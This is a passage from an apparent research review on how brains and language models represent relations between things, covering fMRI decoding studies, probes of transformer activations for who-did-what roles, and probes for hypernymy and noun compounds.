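The object alone was apparently enough to produce a response in the rear of the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. The posterior superior temporal sulcus, an area associated with social perception, is the best candidate for a response to the interaction itself. The evidence isn't strong, because the drop from the full interaction to the average had a one-tailed p-value of 0.043, which would be 0.086 in a two-tailed test.

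The isolated pictures also appeared in the first ten scanning runs and the full interactions in the last four, so a change in the scanner signal between runs could have made the classifier transfer poorly. Such a change can't have reduced transfer in every region, since the place area showed no drop.

More importantly, the second experiment had no pairs without an interaction. Two things shown together may produce a response unlike the average because one of them draws more attention. The pasted pairs in the first experiment controlled for this, but posture varied in that experiment. Showing a person in a pushing posture next to a cart, without contact, would control for both.

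The result also depends on where the isolated objects appear. Suppose an area represents an elephant above a bus by adding a pattern for "elephant at the top" to one for "bus at the bottom", as in a tensor product representation. If the isolated objects appear at those same positions, the pattern for the pair is exactly the sum of their patterns, yet the area still distinguishes an elephant above a bus from a bus above an elephant. If the isolated objects appear in the centre, the average of their patterns is the same for both arrangements. Finding nothing beyond the average is therefore weak evidence that an area ignores the relation.

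### Training on some objects and testing on others

Cross-decoding means training a classifier on one kind of stimulus and testing it on another. Baldassano and colleagues did this between pairs and isolated parts, but researchers can also do it between objects. For example, people might see someone pushing or pulling a cart or a suitcase. The researcher trains a classifier to tell pushing from pulling with the cart and tests it with the suitcase.

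Let $g$ be the part of the difference between pushing and pulling that is the same for all objects, and $h$ the part that is specific to one object. A simple classifier that uses the difference for the cart as its weights then separates the two suitcase pictures by

$$(g+h_{\text{cart}})\cdot(g+h_{\text{suitcase}}) = \|g\|^2,$$

provided that $g$ and the object-specific parts are all at right angles. Only the shared part survives, so success on the suitcase shows that the two cases have something in common. It doesn't show that this is the relation, because someone pushing a cart leans forward, and so does someone pushing a suitcase.

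The two analyses therefore catch different alternatives. The table assumes that the isolated people keep their posture and that noise is negligible.

| What the area encodes | Does the pair differ from the average of its parts? | Does the classifier work on new objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object | no | no |
| The person's posture | no | yes |
| A separate pattern for each action with each object | yes | no |
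| The same pattern for every case of pushing | yes | yes |
| Visible contact that differs between pushing and pulling | yes | yes |

Comparing the pattern for an interaction with the average of the patterns for its parts can rule out posture as the explanation, which cross-decoding can't do. But only cross-decoding can show that a code generalises, because a pattern specific to pushing carts would also differ from the average. Neither analysis separates a relation from a visible sign of it, so researchers still have to control the pictures. Baldassano and colleagues always tested on new images, but used the same kinds of object as in training, so their results don't show whether a pattern for pushing a cart would also fit pushing a pram.

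*A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* (2024) tested containment and support in a fast behavioural task that did not require viewers to attend to the relation. They confused pictures of the same relation even when the objects were different. These errors suggest that vision uses a common code for containment across different objects, but they can't show where in the brain that code is.

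Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, recorded from electrodes in the superior parietal lobule of two people with paralysis. Neurons that were especially active when participants judged the stability of block towers or watched physical events also carried information about whether moving objects would collide. Towers and moving objects look different, so simple visual resemblance is unlikely to explain the overlap. But the same neurons can respond in unrelated patterns during two tasks, so the overlap is weaker evidence for a common code than successful cross-decoding would be.

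### Outline, distance, familiarity and attention

Interacting objects often touch and form a single outline. Baldassano and colleagues matched their pasted pairs to the real interactions in relative size, spread around the centre of the screen and total number of pixels. They placed people in front of horses but behind guitars, as in the real photographs. The drop was also larger in the EBA than in early visual areas (p = 0.019), so a simple difference in appearance is less likely to be the whole explanation.

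Flipping the bodies in a pair preserves each outline but moves the faces and hands away from the middle of the picture. Showing the bodies as moving points of light removed the outlines, but the relevant body parts were still closer together in the facing pairs. The distance between whole bodies was almost identical, at 82.88 pixels for facing pairs and 83.06 for the others.

Absolute position is a separate problem, which Hayworth and colleagues addressed with equivalent shifts. *Distinct Neural Substrates for Maintaining Locations and Spatial Relations in Working Memory* (2016) found that activity in visual cortex was more specific to one quarter of the visual field when people remembered a location than when they remembered a relation. Several other regions also differed between the two tasks, so a brain area that tracks objects' locations may not track their relations.

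Familiarity is harder to remove, because a person riding a horse is a more familiar sight than a person pasted over one. Margalit, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *The Lateral Occipital Complex shows no net response to object familiarity*, arranged identical parts into familiar and novel objects and found no overall difference in the LOC's response, so familiarity is a less likely reason for its stronger response to interacting pairs. But they rearranged the parts of single objects rather than pairs of objects, and the pattern across voxels can change even when the overall response does not.

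*Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes* (Faivre, Dubois and colleagues, 2019) did find a difference in the LOC between ordinary and odd scenes, such as a man drinking from a bottle and a man drinking from a flashlight. But the object changes too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the relation. The results, from 18 people, were also not significant under one of the study's corrections for multiple comparisons. The study is more useful on the effect of the task. The frontal areas still differed between the two kinds of scene, and the need to judge whether a scene made sense can't explain that difference, because participants rated only how clearly they saw each picture.

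Viewers may also look longer at interacting objects. Baldassano and colleagues had everyone detect repeated or mirrored images, but giving everyone the same task doesn't guarantee equal attention. A separate experiment tested the role of attention more directly and found that the LOC responded more strongly to objects positioned for use together, whether or not people attended to them.

*Parsing rooms* (2019) compared normal rooms with randomly arranged ones and found effects in two scene areas but not in the LOC. The paper argues that a difference in attention should have affected the LOC too. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because the absence of an effect in one area is weak evidence of where people were looking.

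### Which of these cues exist in text?

Some of the visual cues have close counterparts in sentences, while others disappear.

| Cue in pictures | Closest counterpart in text |
|---|---|
| Outline and overlap | None |
| Distance between objects | Number of tokens between the nouns |
| Absolute position | Position of each noun in the sentence |
| Familiar arrangement | Plausibility of the sentence |
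| Posture | Word forms that reveal a role, such as "he" and "him" |
| The viewer's attention | No direct counterpart, though the prompt can direct a model towards the relation |

A transformer's attention layers are part of the computation that may build the relation, so they are not a counterpart to a viewer's attention, and a researcher shouldn't try to hold them constant.

Researchers can apply cross-decoding directly to language models by testing on held-out words. Comparing a sentence's activation with the average for its isolated words is less useful, because a transformer combines words nonlinearly and the two may differ even if the activation doesn't encode who did what. The average is also the same for both sentences in a role-swapped pair, so researchers can compare the sentences with each other instead.

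Artificial networks may not average objects as the brain tends to. *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* (2023) compared part of the LOC with image-recognition networks, using single objects and pairs drawn from bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes. It found that the brain region and the networks represent pairs differently. A researcher using the average of single-word activations as a baseline for a language model should therefore first check how well it predicts the model's activations for a plain list of the same words.

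## Do language models' activations tell role-swapped sentences apart?

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish "The lawyer saved the author" from "The author saved the lawyer", but recent language models can. A linear probe can identify the subject and object of a simple active sentence from one activation at its end, with very few errors. It is less clear whether activations represent the agent in the same way in actives, passives and clefts. The most careful study of that question found little sign of the same representation in the end-of-sentence activation, but it tested older models with a classifier that may have been too limited.

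### Early tests on sentence vectors

The first controlled tests examined sentence vectors, each a single list of numbers that an older model computed for a whole sentence. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed testing these vectors with simple classifiers and specially built sentences, and tried this on a small set of active and passive sentences.

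In 2018, Ettinger and colleagues extended the method, taking their controls from brain imaging and psycholinguistics. Their classifier received a noun, a verb and a sentence vector, and predicted whether the noun was the agent of that verb. For "professor", "help" and "the professor helped the student", the correct answer is yes. They also used sentences such as "the student that the professor helped was sleeping", where the student is the agent of "sleep" but not of "help". The classifier therefore couldn't succeed by labelling each noun as an agent or a patient regardless of the verb.

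They also held out combinations of nouns and verbs. If a test question was about "professor" and "help", the training questions included each word but never the two together. The test couldn't include new words because the classifier received words as arbitrary codes and had to learn each one in training.

*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), a report on a competition between sentence-encoding systems, compared vectors for generated sentences that varied in roles and negation. Sentences that shared more structural features, such as tense, negation or subject, had more similar vectors. Transformers later showed the same pattern.

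### Training on ordinary text, testing on exchanged nouns

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, studied the early transformers BERT and GPT-2. They took 864 subjects and 864 objects from grammatically annotated text and trained a probe at each layer to tell subjects from objects using the activation at the noun. Each probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units. They also trained a probe on the static embeddings, which contain no information about context or position.

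They used this extra probe to sort the test nouns into prototypical ones, whose role it guessed correctly from the word alone, and non-prototypical ones, whose role it guessed wrong. In "The chef chopped the onion", for example, both nouns might be prototypical. For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high in every layer. For non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers mostly gave the wrong role, accuracy rose gradually through the first half of the network, and only the later layers were reliable.

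Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns starts low because they are defined as the nouns the static probe gets wrong. This sorting may also explain a little of the early rise, since a separately trained probe makes slightly different mistakes. But reliable classification in the later layers requires information from the rest of the sentence.

Average accuracy on ordinary text hides most of the difference between probes on non-prototypical nouns. If 80% of the nouns are prototypical, a probe that uses only the word scores 80%, and one that also classifies half of the remaining nouns correctly scores 90%. Researchers who saw only these averages might conclude that the first layer already represents grammatical roles well.

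In a second experiment, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the same probes on sentence pairs with subject and object exchanged, such as "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions accurately, so they had found a signal that depends on word order even though they were trained on ordinary text. Testing on ordinary text is the greater risk, but probes trained on it can still miss a weak signal in the early layers, because word meaning already gives most of the answers in such text. Training on swapped pairs would show whether such a signal exists.

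The scrambled-word control, which moved no word more than two places, rules out rough sentence position as the explanation. However, moving a noun two places can carry it across the verb, so scrambling also destroys the cue "comes before the verb". The GPT-2 results suggest that this cue matters. They resembled the BERT results, even though GPT-2 has processed only "The onion" when it reaches "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef". A probe can still succeed there because English subjects usually come before the verb. The study claims only to detect grammatical subjects and objects, and detecting agents would require passive sentences.

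### Which sentences have similar activations?

Denning and colleagues included passives from the start. Their first experiment used 94 base sentences, each with four variations. For "The lawyer saved the author", these were:

| | Same roles | Opposite roles |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The attorney rescued the writer | The author saved the lawyer |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

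The most important comparison is between the passive paraphrase and the swapped active, which both keep the base sentence's nouns and verb. If roles matter more than grammatical form, the base sentence's activation should be closer to the paraphrase's than to the swapped active's. The reverse should hold if form matters more.

The researchers tested BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion. They read the activation at the full stop, except in BERT, where they used a special token that stands for the whole input. Before calculating cosines, they standardised each number in the activation against a large sample of text so that a few very large values wouldn't dominate the cosines.

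In all four models, the swapped active was closer to the original sentence than the passive paraphrase was. The estimated chance that a randomly chosen set of sentences would show this difference had a 95% confidence interval of 95% to 100% for BERT and 77% to 91% for Llama 2, where the effect was least consistent. The result held across layers.

Word overlap alone predicts this pattern. Both variations put the author first and the lawyer last, so they differ from the base sentence equally in noun order. But the swapped active has exactly the same words as the base, while the passive adds "was" and "by". If each sentence is represented by its word counts, the cosines with the base sentence are

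$$\cos(\text{base},\text{swapped}) = \frac{7}{\sqrt{7}\sqrt{7}} = 1, \qquad \cos(\text{base},\text{passive}) = \frac{7}{\sqrt{7}\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.88.$$

Activations without role information could therefore produce the same ranking. Activations with clear role information could too, as long as changing the sentence to the passive moves them further than swapping the roles does. The experiment supports the claim that roles affect overall similarity less than grammatical form and its function words do, but it can't show that the role information is missing.

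Shared words mattered elsewhere too. In every model, the role-swapped sentence was closer to the base sentence than one that kept the roles but used synonyms. For example, if the base was "The lawyer saved the author", then "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to it than "The attorney rescued the writer" was.

### How people judge similarity

Denning and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical), and analysed the answers of 117. People showed the opposite pattern to the models. They rated the passive paraphrase as far more similar to the base sentence than the swapped active was (z = 9.27), and about as similar as the version with synonyms. They rated the swapped active as no more similar to the base sentence than the version in which the words, voice and roles had all changed.

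But people don't always give roles this much weight. In *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning*, Arana, Hagoort and colleagues (2023) asked 100 German speakers to arrange sentences on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The 48 sentences described events such as a surgeon comforting a carpenter. Among the 86 participants they analysed, similarity mainly followed whether the verbs were communicative or physical (correlation 0.86). Whether a profession appeared in the same role had no detectable effect on the raw judgments (p = 0.46).

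The researchers then split the judgments into five components. One reflected the professions of the agent and patient, and in it they did find an effect of role (one-sided p = 0.039). That evidence is weak because they picked the component after seeing that it correlated with agents and patients. All the sentences also had the same word order, so role and position were confounded.

The two studies probably differ because of the task. Denning and colleagues' participants compared two sentences at a time, and the critical pairs differed mainly in roles and voice. Arana and colleagues showed participants up to ten sentences with different verbs and professions, which were easy to sort by verb. Human ratings show that people can use roles when judging similarity, but people don't give roles a fixed weight that a model's activations ought to match.

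### Twelve constructions and a shortcut

Roles could occupy a small part of an activation and hardly affect the cosine. In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues used linear classifiers to look for such a part. They wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about someone giving something to someone else. Each set had 12 constructions, each in two versions with opposite roles. The constructions varied in whether they were active or passive, whether they used the form "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and whether they were simple sentences or clefts.

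The classifier received the difference between two activations from the same set and predicted whether the two sentences had the same roles. In each of 66 folds, the researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two. Each fold had 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs.

The researchers used so many constructions to block the shortcut based on noun order and "by", which counts two sentences as having the same roles if they differ in both or in neither. However, only one of the 12 actually breaks this rule:

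- "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to" puts the woman first without using "by", although the man is the agent.
- In the other six active constructions, the agent comes before the recipient.
- In all five passives, the recipient comes before the agent, and "by" is present.

A classifier that followed the shortcut perfectly would get every test pair right in the 55 folds without the exceptional construction and every pair wrong in the other 11, averaging 83%. The design therefore exposes the shortcut, but only if you compare accuracy across folds.

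The classifiers trained on activations fell far short of 83% accuracy. Many beat chance, but most scored below 60%. The best result was at layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.4% to 66.7%. Accuracy at that layer ranged from 32% to 99.5% across folds and was at or below chance in nearly 35% of them, so the classifier didn't transfer reliably to new constructions.

### A difficult question for a linear classifier

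The low scores may partly come from asking whether two sentences match. Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the activations for the two versions of construction $i$, one with the man as the agent and the other with the woman. A linear classifier computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. If the researcher always subtracts construction $j$ from construction $i$, then

$$s(A_i-A_j) + s(B_i-B_j) = s(A_i-B_j) + s(B_i-A_j),$$

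because both sides equal $w\cdot(A_i+B_i-A_j-B_j)+2b$. The pairs on the left have the same roles and those on the right have opposite roles. To get all four right, the classifier would need a positive sum on the left and a negative one on the right, which is impossible. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 75%, however clearly the activations encode the roles.

One fold reached 99.5%, so the researchers can't always have subtracted in this order. The limit disappears if they always subtract the second version from the first, but the classifier then needs a single direction that separates the first version from the second in all 50 sets. If the nouns vary between sets, a tensor product representation would give each noun pair a different direction, and a single classifier would have to fit them all. Asking which of two named people is the agent would avoid this problem.

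The similarities between activations gave slightly more evidence that the models distinguish roles. When two constructions differed in only one grammatical feature, activations were more similar for sentences with the same roles than for sentences with opposite roles in GPT-2 (z = 5.06), Llama 2 (z = 3.52) and Persimmon (z = 4.70), but not in BERT. With two or three differences, the effect disappeared or, in GPT-2, reversed.

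When none of these features differed, all four models placed sentences with opposite roles closer together than sentences with the same roles. The comparison is uneven because two sentences with the same nouns and roles must differ in construction, or they would be the same sentence, while two sentences with opposite roles can share a construction.

### Roles in BERT's attention

Each attention head in an attention layer assigns weights that determine how much the computation at one token draws on each of the others. Denning and colleagues trained classifiers on these weights in BERT, the only model they tested in which a word can draw on later words. For each sentence, they used ten weights between the verb and the nouns.

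The best of the 144 heads, in layer 11, reached 79%, with a confidence interval of 78.4% to 80.1%. A classifier that relied on the shortcut would score 100% on some folds and 0% on others, giving an interval of roughly 74% to 92%. The head's much narrower interval means that it did about equally well with the exceptional construction, so the shortcut can't explain its accuracy. In most constructions, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, regardless of their positions in the sentence.

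The comparison between attention and activations isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant words for the attention classifier. That classifier received 20 numbers per sentence pair, while the activation classifier had to find the roles among hundreds or thousands. The attention head's output also goes into the residual stream of the attending word, so role information might be easier to find at the verb or the nouns than at the special token. In the first experiment, the researchers tried BERT's verb token and averages over all tokens and got the same overall result, but that test used cosines, which can miss a small role signal.

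They also used people's ratings as a benchmark. When the constructions differed in one or two features, 70.3% of participants rated pairs with the same roles as more similar. People may be better at telling roles apart than this, because someone who knows exactly who gave the milk may still judge similarity by grammatical form.

All four models are several years old. Denning and colleagues chose models trained only to predict words, not on human feedback. They found no improvement with size, but their largest model had only 8 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't establish what current models do.

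### Subject and object from one activation

Zhang and McCoy used newer models and a simpler set of sentences. They tested three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and three embedding models (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B). Embedding models produce one vector for a whole text, which is used to search and compare texts.

All the sentences followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef". The researchers used the same 77 occupations as subjects and objects and combined them in every possible way with five verbs, which gives 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences. Every pair of occupations therefore appears in both orders with every verb.

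For each model, linear probes classified the subject and the object from 77 possibilities. They correctly identified 99.3% of subjects and 96.5% of objects for ModernBERT, and 99.8% and 99.9% for EmbeddingGemma. Accuracy was also high for probes on the language models' activations at the full stop. A probe that recognised both nouns but not their order would score only about 51%, including the few sentences in which both nouns are the same. These activations therefore distinguish role-swapped sentences.

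However, the subject is always both the agent and the first noun, so the probes could be detecting noun order. The researchers also split the sentences at random, with 80% for training, so they hardly tested the probes on new pairings.

### What the tensor product fits add

Zhang and McCoy also fitted a tensor product representation to each model's activations. They measured the fit with R², the proportion of the variation in the activations that the representation reproduces.

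| Model | Type | R² on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

They suggest that the language models fit less well because their training doesn't directly optimise the activation at the full stop to represent the sentence.

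The R² values support the idea that the contributions of the subject, verb and object roughly add up, but not that the model uses tensor products, which multiply a noun vector by a role vector. The fit has a vector of at least 128 numbers for each word, but the sentences contain only 82 different nouns and verbs. With so many numbers per word, the final linear step of the fit can turn "actor as subject" and "actor as object" into two completely unrelated vectors. The fit can therefore reproduce any code that adds one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object, even if the code's two vectors for "actor" have nothing in common.

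A better test is to leave out some combinations of noun and role and see whether the fit can predict them. The researchers ran an exploratory experiment of this kind and found that the fit generalised to the missing combinations, which is more persuasive evidence for a shared noun vector.

R² also doesn't measure how much of the activation depends on roles. Suppose noun $n$ contributes $m_n + d_n$ as a subject and $m_n - d_n$ as an object. Swapping the actor and the chef then changes the activation by $2(d_{\text{chef}} - d_{\text{actor}})$, because the shared parts $m_n$ cancel. If the $d_n$ are small, a fit that uses the same vector for a noun in both positions could also have a high R². Zhang and McCoy could check this by running that fit.

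They also tested whether the fits could predict the effect of editing activations. Given "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "linguist". The researchers replaced activations in a matching prompt about an actor with those from this prompt, either directly or using a difference calculated from the fit. The two methods had almost identical effects, with correlations of at least 0.9998. The prompt doesn't test roles properly, even though it includes both an active and a passive, because the second sentence already mentions the student. A model can therefore get the right answer by choosing the only other person, without using any information about who saw whom.

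### Why both results can hold

Denning and colleagues' classifiers did barely better than chance, while Zhang and McCoy's probes were almost perfect. Both groups used their language models' activations at the full stop, but for different tasks.

| | Denning and colleagues | Zhang and McCoy |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2, Persimmon | Three newer language models and three embedding models |
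| Constructions | 12 | 1 |
| Question | Do two sentences have the same roles? | Which noun is the subject, and which is the object? |
| New in the test | Two constructions | Individual sentences |

Suppose an activation separately encodes the first noun, the second noun and whether the sentence is passive. Linear probes can then identify the subject and object perfectly in active sentences. But a linear classifier that has to recognise the same roles across active and passive sentences will fail, because finding the agent requires combining noun order with voice.

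The cosines in the first experiment don't conflict with accurate probes either. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 are about 0.14 apart. If the rest of the sentence shifts the activations along the line between them with a standard deviation of only 0.02, a probe can separate the two with over 99.9% accuracy. A passive paraphrase with a cosine of 0.90 would be about 0.45 from the original, so the swapped sentence would be closer to the original than the paraphrase is, but still easy to distinguish from it.

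A linear probe can also fail to recover information that the network contains and uses. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, to reverse sequences of six tokens. One type, a gated recurrent unit, reversed every test sequence, so its internal state must have contained the complete order. Yet a linear probe recovered the first token from that state in only 58.7% of cases. Low probe scores on hidden activations, such as those in Denning and colleagues' second experiment, are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks role information.

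A direct way to connect the two studies would be to train Zhang and McCoy's subject probe on active sentences and test it on passive sentences made from the same nouns, but neither study includes this test.

### A comparison with the brain

In *When word order matters* (eLife, 2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki directly compared transformers with brain activity. They wrote six sets of 18 sentences, with many words shared within each set. One base sentence was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variations added details or replaced a word, which changed the vocabulary but kept much of the structure. Others swapped the nouns, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

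The researchers scanned 39 people and analysed 30, excluding seven for poor answers to comprehension questions and two for moving too much. Each person read the 108 sentences up to four times in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to test whether sentences that were similar according to a model also produced similar brain activity. They compared four kinds of model:

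- averages of static word vectors;
- five transformers, whose results they averaged;
- graphs that explicitly represent who did what;
- a hybrid that averages word vectors separately for each role and compares the roles one by one.

Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every kind of model correlated positively with activity in the language network, and the transformers did no better than averaged word vectors (p = 0.50). Most of these pairs combine sentences from different sets, which use different words, so a model can do well without representing structure. The result was different for the 918 pairs whose sentences come from the same set. The table also shows how well the models matched similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people.

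| Model | Correlation with language network | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The negative correlation for averaged word vectors makes sense given the design. Exchanging nouns changed the brain patterns more than adding details did, even though it hardly changes which words a sentence contains. The hybrid model matched the brain significantly better than the transformers did (p < 0.0001), as the researchers had predicted, but 0.070 is a small correlation. People's own ratings hardly correlated with the brain data. Fodor and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that rating pairs of sentences draws attention to different features than reading them one at a time.

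The study can't separate roles from word position, because every sentence is active. Two sentences with the same agent usually also mention that person in the same place. The results held after controlling for similarity in visual cortex, so the appearance of the sentences is unlikely to explain them, but a brain area that tracks noun order could produce the same pattern. Frankland and Greene's experiments with passives better separate roles from word position.

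Visual similarity affected the transformer results. In Llama 3, two of the earliest layers matched the brain best across all pairs, but the similarities between sentences in those layers largely reflected sentence length and appearance. After the researchers controlled for activity in visual cortex, the best match was around layer 28.

The hybrid's better score also doesn't mean that transformers lack role information. The researchers used GPT-4, itself a transformer, to assign the roles for the hybrid. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentences' similarity directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 within the sets, a higher correlation than any other model they tested achieved.

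## What can be done when the words themselves fix the relation?

For some relations, the ordered pair of words determines the label, so no stimulus set can fully meet the balance criterion. A coin can be in a box or on it, but Paris is the capital of France regardless of the sentence. Including "Paris is the capital of Italy" would test how a model handles a false sentence, but it wouldn't change the stored fact. Word meanings raise the same difficulty, since a dog is always an animal.

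Researchers can still control for some of the information in the words. They can balance the data so that no single word predicts the relation, keep the test words out of training, or look for word pairs that stand in more than one relation.

### A word that is usually the broader one

In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that received the static vectors of two words and predicted whether one was a hypernym of the other, meaning a broader term, as "animal" is for "dog". They concluded that the classifiers had learned whether a single word is typically a hypernym. If "animal" is the hypernym in many training pairs, its presence in a new pair is almost enough for the classifier to predict the relation.

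One test removed a word from the classifier's input. Another recombined words from true pairs into false ones, such as "banana" and "animal". A classifier that recognises the relation should reject these pairs, but this one often accepted them.

The arithmetic shows why a linear classifier struggles here. Given the vectors $x$ and $y$ of the two words, it computes $s(x,y) = w_1 \cdot x + w_2 \cdot y + b$, and therefore

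$$s(\text{dog},\text{animal}) + s(\text{car},\text{vehicle}) = s(\text{dog},\text{vehicle}) + s(\text{car},\text{animal}).$$

The true pairs on the left need positive scores and the false pairs on the right need negative ones, so the classifier can get at most three of the four right, as with position and voice.

These four pairs can test whether a language model has combined the two words before the probe reads its activations. Every word occurs once in a true pair and once in a false one. If a linear probe classifies all four pairs correctly, the activations contain information about the combination. That information could still be only association, because "dog" and "animal" appear together in text more often than "dog" and "vehicle". The false pairs should therefore include associated words, such as "dog" and "kennel".

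A vocabulary split, which holds out the test words from training, prevents a classifier from relying on having memorized "animal", but it loses many word pairs. If each word has an 80% probability of going into the training vocabulary, both words of a pair go there in 64% of cases and both go into the test vocabulary in only 4%. The researcher has to discard the remaining 32%, which have one word in each vocabulary. The classifier can also still use similarity in meaning as a shortcut, since "vehicle" may resemble the general words in the training pairs.

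### Turning a pair around

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) combined a vocabulary split with a test of direction. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet, a lexical database, for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms) and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained linear probes on activations averaged over all tokens.

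In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms, 84% for hyponyms, 75% for hypernyms and 74% for synonyms, compared with 20% for guessing among the five labels. Some of this accuracy may come from the form of the words. Many antonyms differ only by a prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy", and a vocabulary split doesn't keep prefixes out of training. WordNet also records no hypernyms for adjectives, so recognising an adjective rules out two of the five labels.

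For the test of direction, they exchanged the two words and the labels "hypernym" and "hyponym".

| Model | Hypernyms, original order | Hypernyms, reversed | Hyponyms, original order | Hyponyms, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 69% | 60% | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 71% | 63% | 74% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 89% | 65% |

In Llama, the probe got 88% of the original hypernyms right. If it ignored word order, it could score no more than 12% on the reversed ones. It scored 81%, so it does not ignore word order.

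Reversal doesn't rule out the shortcut Levy and colleagues described. Suppose $g$ measures how general a word is, and the probe computes $g(\text{second}) - g(\text{first})$. Exchanging the words changes the sign, so the probe gets both orders right without any information that a dog is an animal. It would also accept "dog" and "vehicle". The unrelated pairs could reveal this only if their words differed in generality as much as the words in the true pairs, and random selection doesn't ensure that.

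Diera and Scherp concluded that the models favour hypernymy over hyponymy. This is hard to interpret because their example of hypernymy is "dog" followed by "animal" where they describe the dataset, but "animal" followed by "dog" where they describe the reversal test. The two relations also used different pairs, so the larger drop for hyponyms may partly reflect the choice of words. Training on both orders of every pair would give the two relations the same words.

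They attribute the asymmetry to how the features are spread. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation with many features, only a few of which are active at once. After the researchers removed the features that mattered most to the probe, its answer changed from correct to wrong in 35% of cases for hypernyms and 41% for hyponyms. The probe's margin over the next-best relation fell by 0.18 standardised units for hypernyms and 0.94 for hyponyms. The margins support their explanation much better than the changed answers do.

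Changing the wording also lowered the probes' accuracy, which fell from an average of 72% across Llama's layers to 47% on "A occurs with B", a sentence frame absent from training. The best layer remained accurate, but choosing the best of 32 layers after seeing the test results biases its measured accuracy upward.

### Compounds that share a word

English compounds such as "mountain breeze" have no separate word for the relation. The breeze is in the mountains, but a "mountain magazine" is about them. A researcher can therefore keep one noun and change the relation without adding a word such as "in" or "about".

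Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?*, used 300 compounds in 60 groups of five, which a psycholinguist had originally compiled for experiments with people. One group was:

| Compound | Relation | Word shared with "mountain breeze" |
|---|---|---|
| mountain breeze | located in | |
| kitchen breeze | located in | breeze |
| storm breeze | during | breeze |
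| mountain cabin | located in | mountain |
| mountain magazine | about | mountain |

Within each group, they tested whether compounds with the same relation had more similar activations. They left out the pair "storm breeze" and "mountain magazine" because the dataset doesn't establish for every group whether those two relations differ. Of the nine remaining pairs, six share a word, and two of those six have the same relation. The other three have no word in common, and one of them has the same relation. Since a third of the pairs have the same relation in both cases, activation similarity that depended only on shared words would have a correlation of exactly zero with the relations.

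The highest correlation was around 0.2, in RoBERTa, a 2019 model based on BERT. Although shared words can't explain this correlation, similarities between the other words might. For example, "kitchen" resembles "mountain" more than "storm" does, because kitchens and mountains are both places. To control for this, Ormerod and colleagues also ran the two nouns through the model in separate sentences, such as "It is a war" and "They are riots" for "war riots", and averaged the activations. RoBERTa's correlation was significantly higher for the intact compound than for the averaged activations in 9 of 12 layers. In XLNet, another 2019 model, no layer showed a significant difference, so its correlation may have come from the individual nouns.

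Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, repeated the study with models that read from left to right. They added "and", "but" or "that" after the compound to read an activation there. Such models also provide a natural baseline, because any correlation at the modifier (the first noun, "mountain") comes only from that word and the words before it. The table gives the highest correlation in any layer.

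| Model | At the modifier | After the compound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Phi-1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The modifier alone thus gives roughly half of the correlation. The rest could come from the second noun alone or from combining the two nouns. In Llama, the correlation was significantly higher for intact compounds than for separate nouns in almost all layers, which suggests that combining the nouns contributes.

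A more detailed analysis seems to contradict this. Thirty-four people had judged which of 18 relations suited each of 60 compounds, and both studies used linear regression to predict these judgments from activations. They trained on 58 compounds and tested whether the predictions for the other two matched the right compounds, where chance was 50%. For Phi and Llama, activations from the separate nouns did nearly as well as activations from the intact compounds. Kendrick and colleagues inferred that these models had learned during training which relations go with which nouns.

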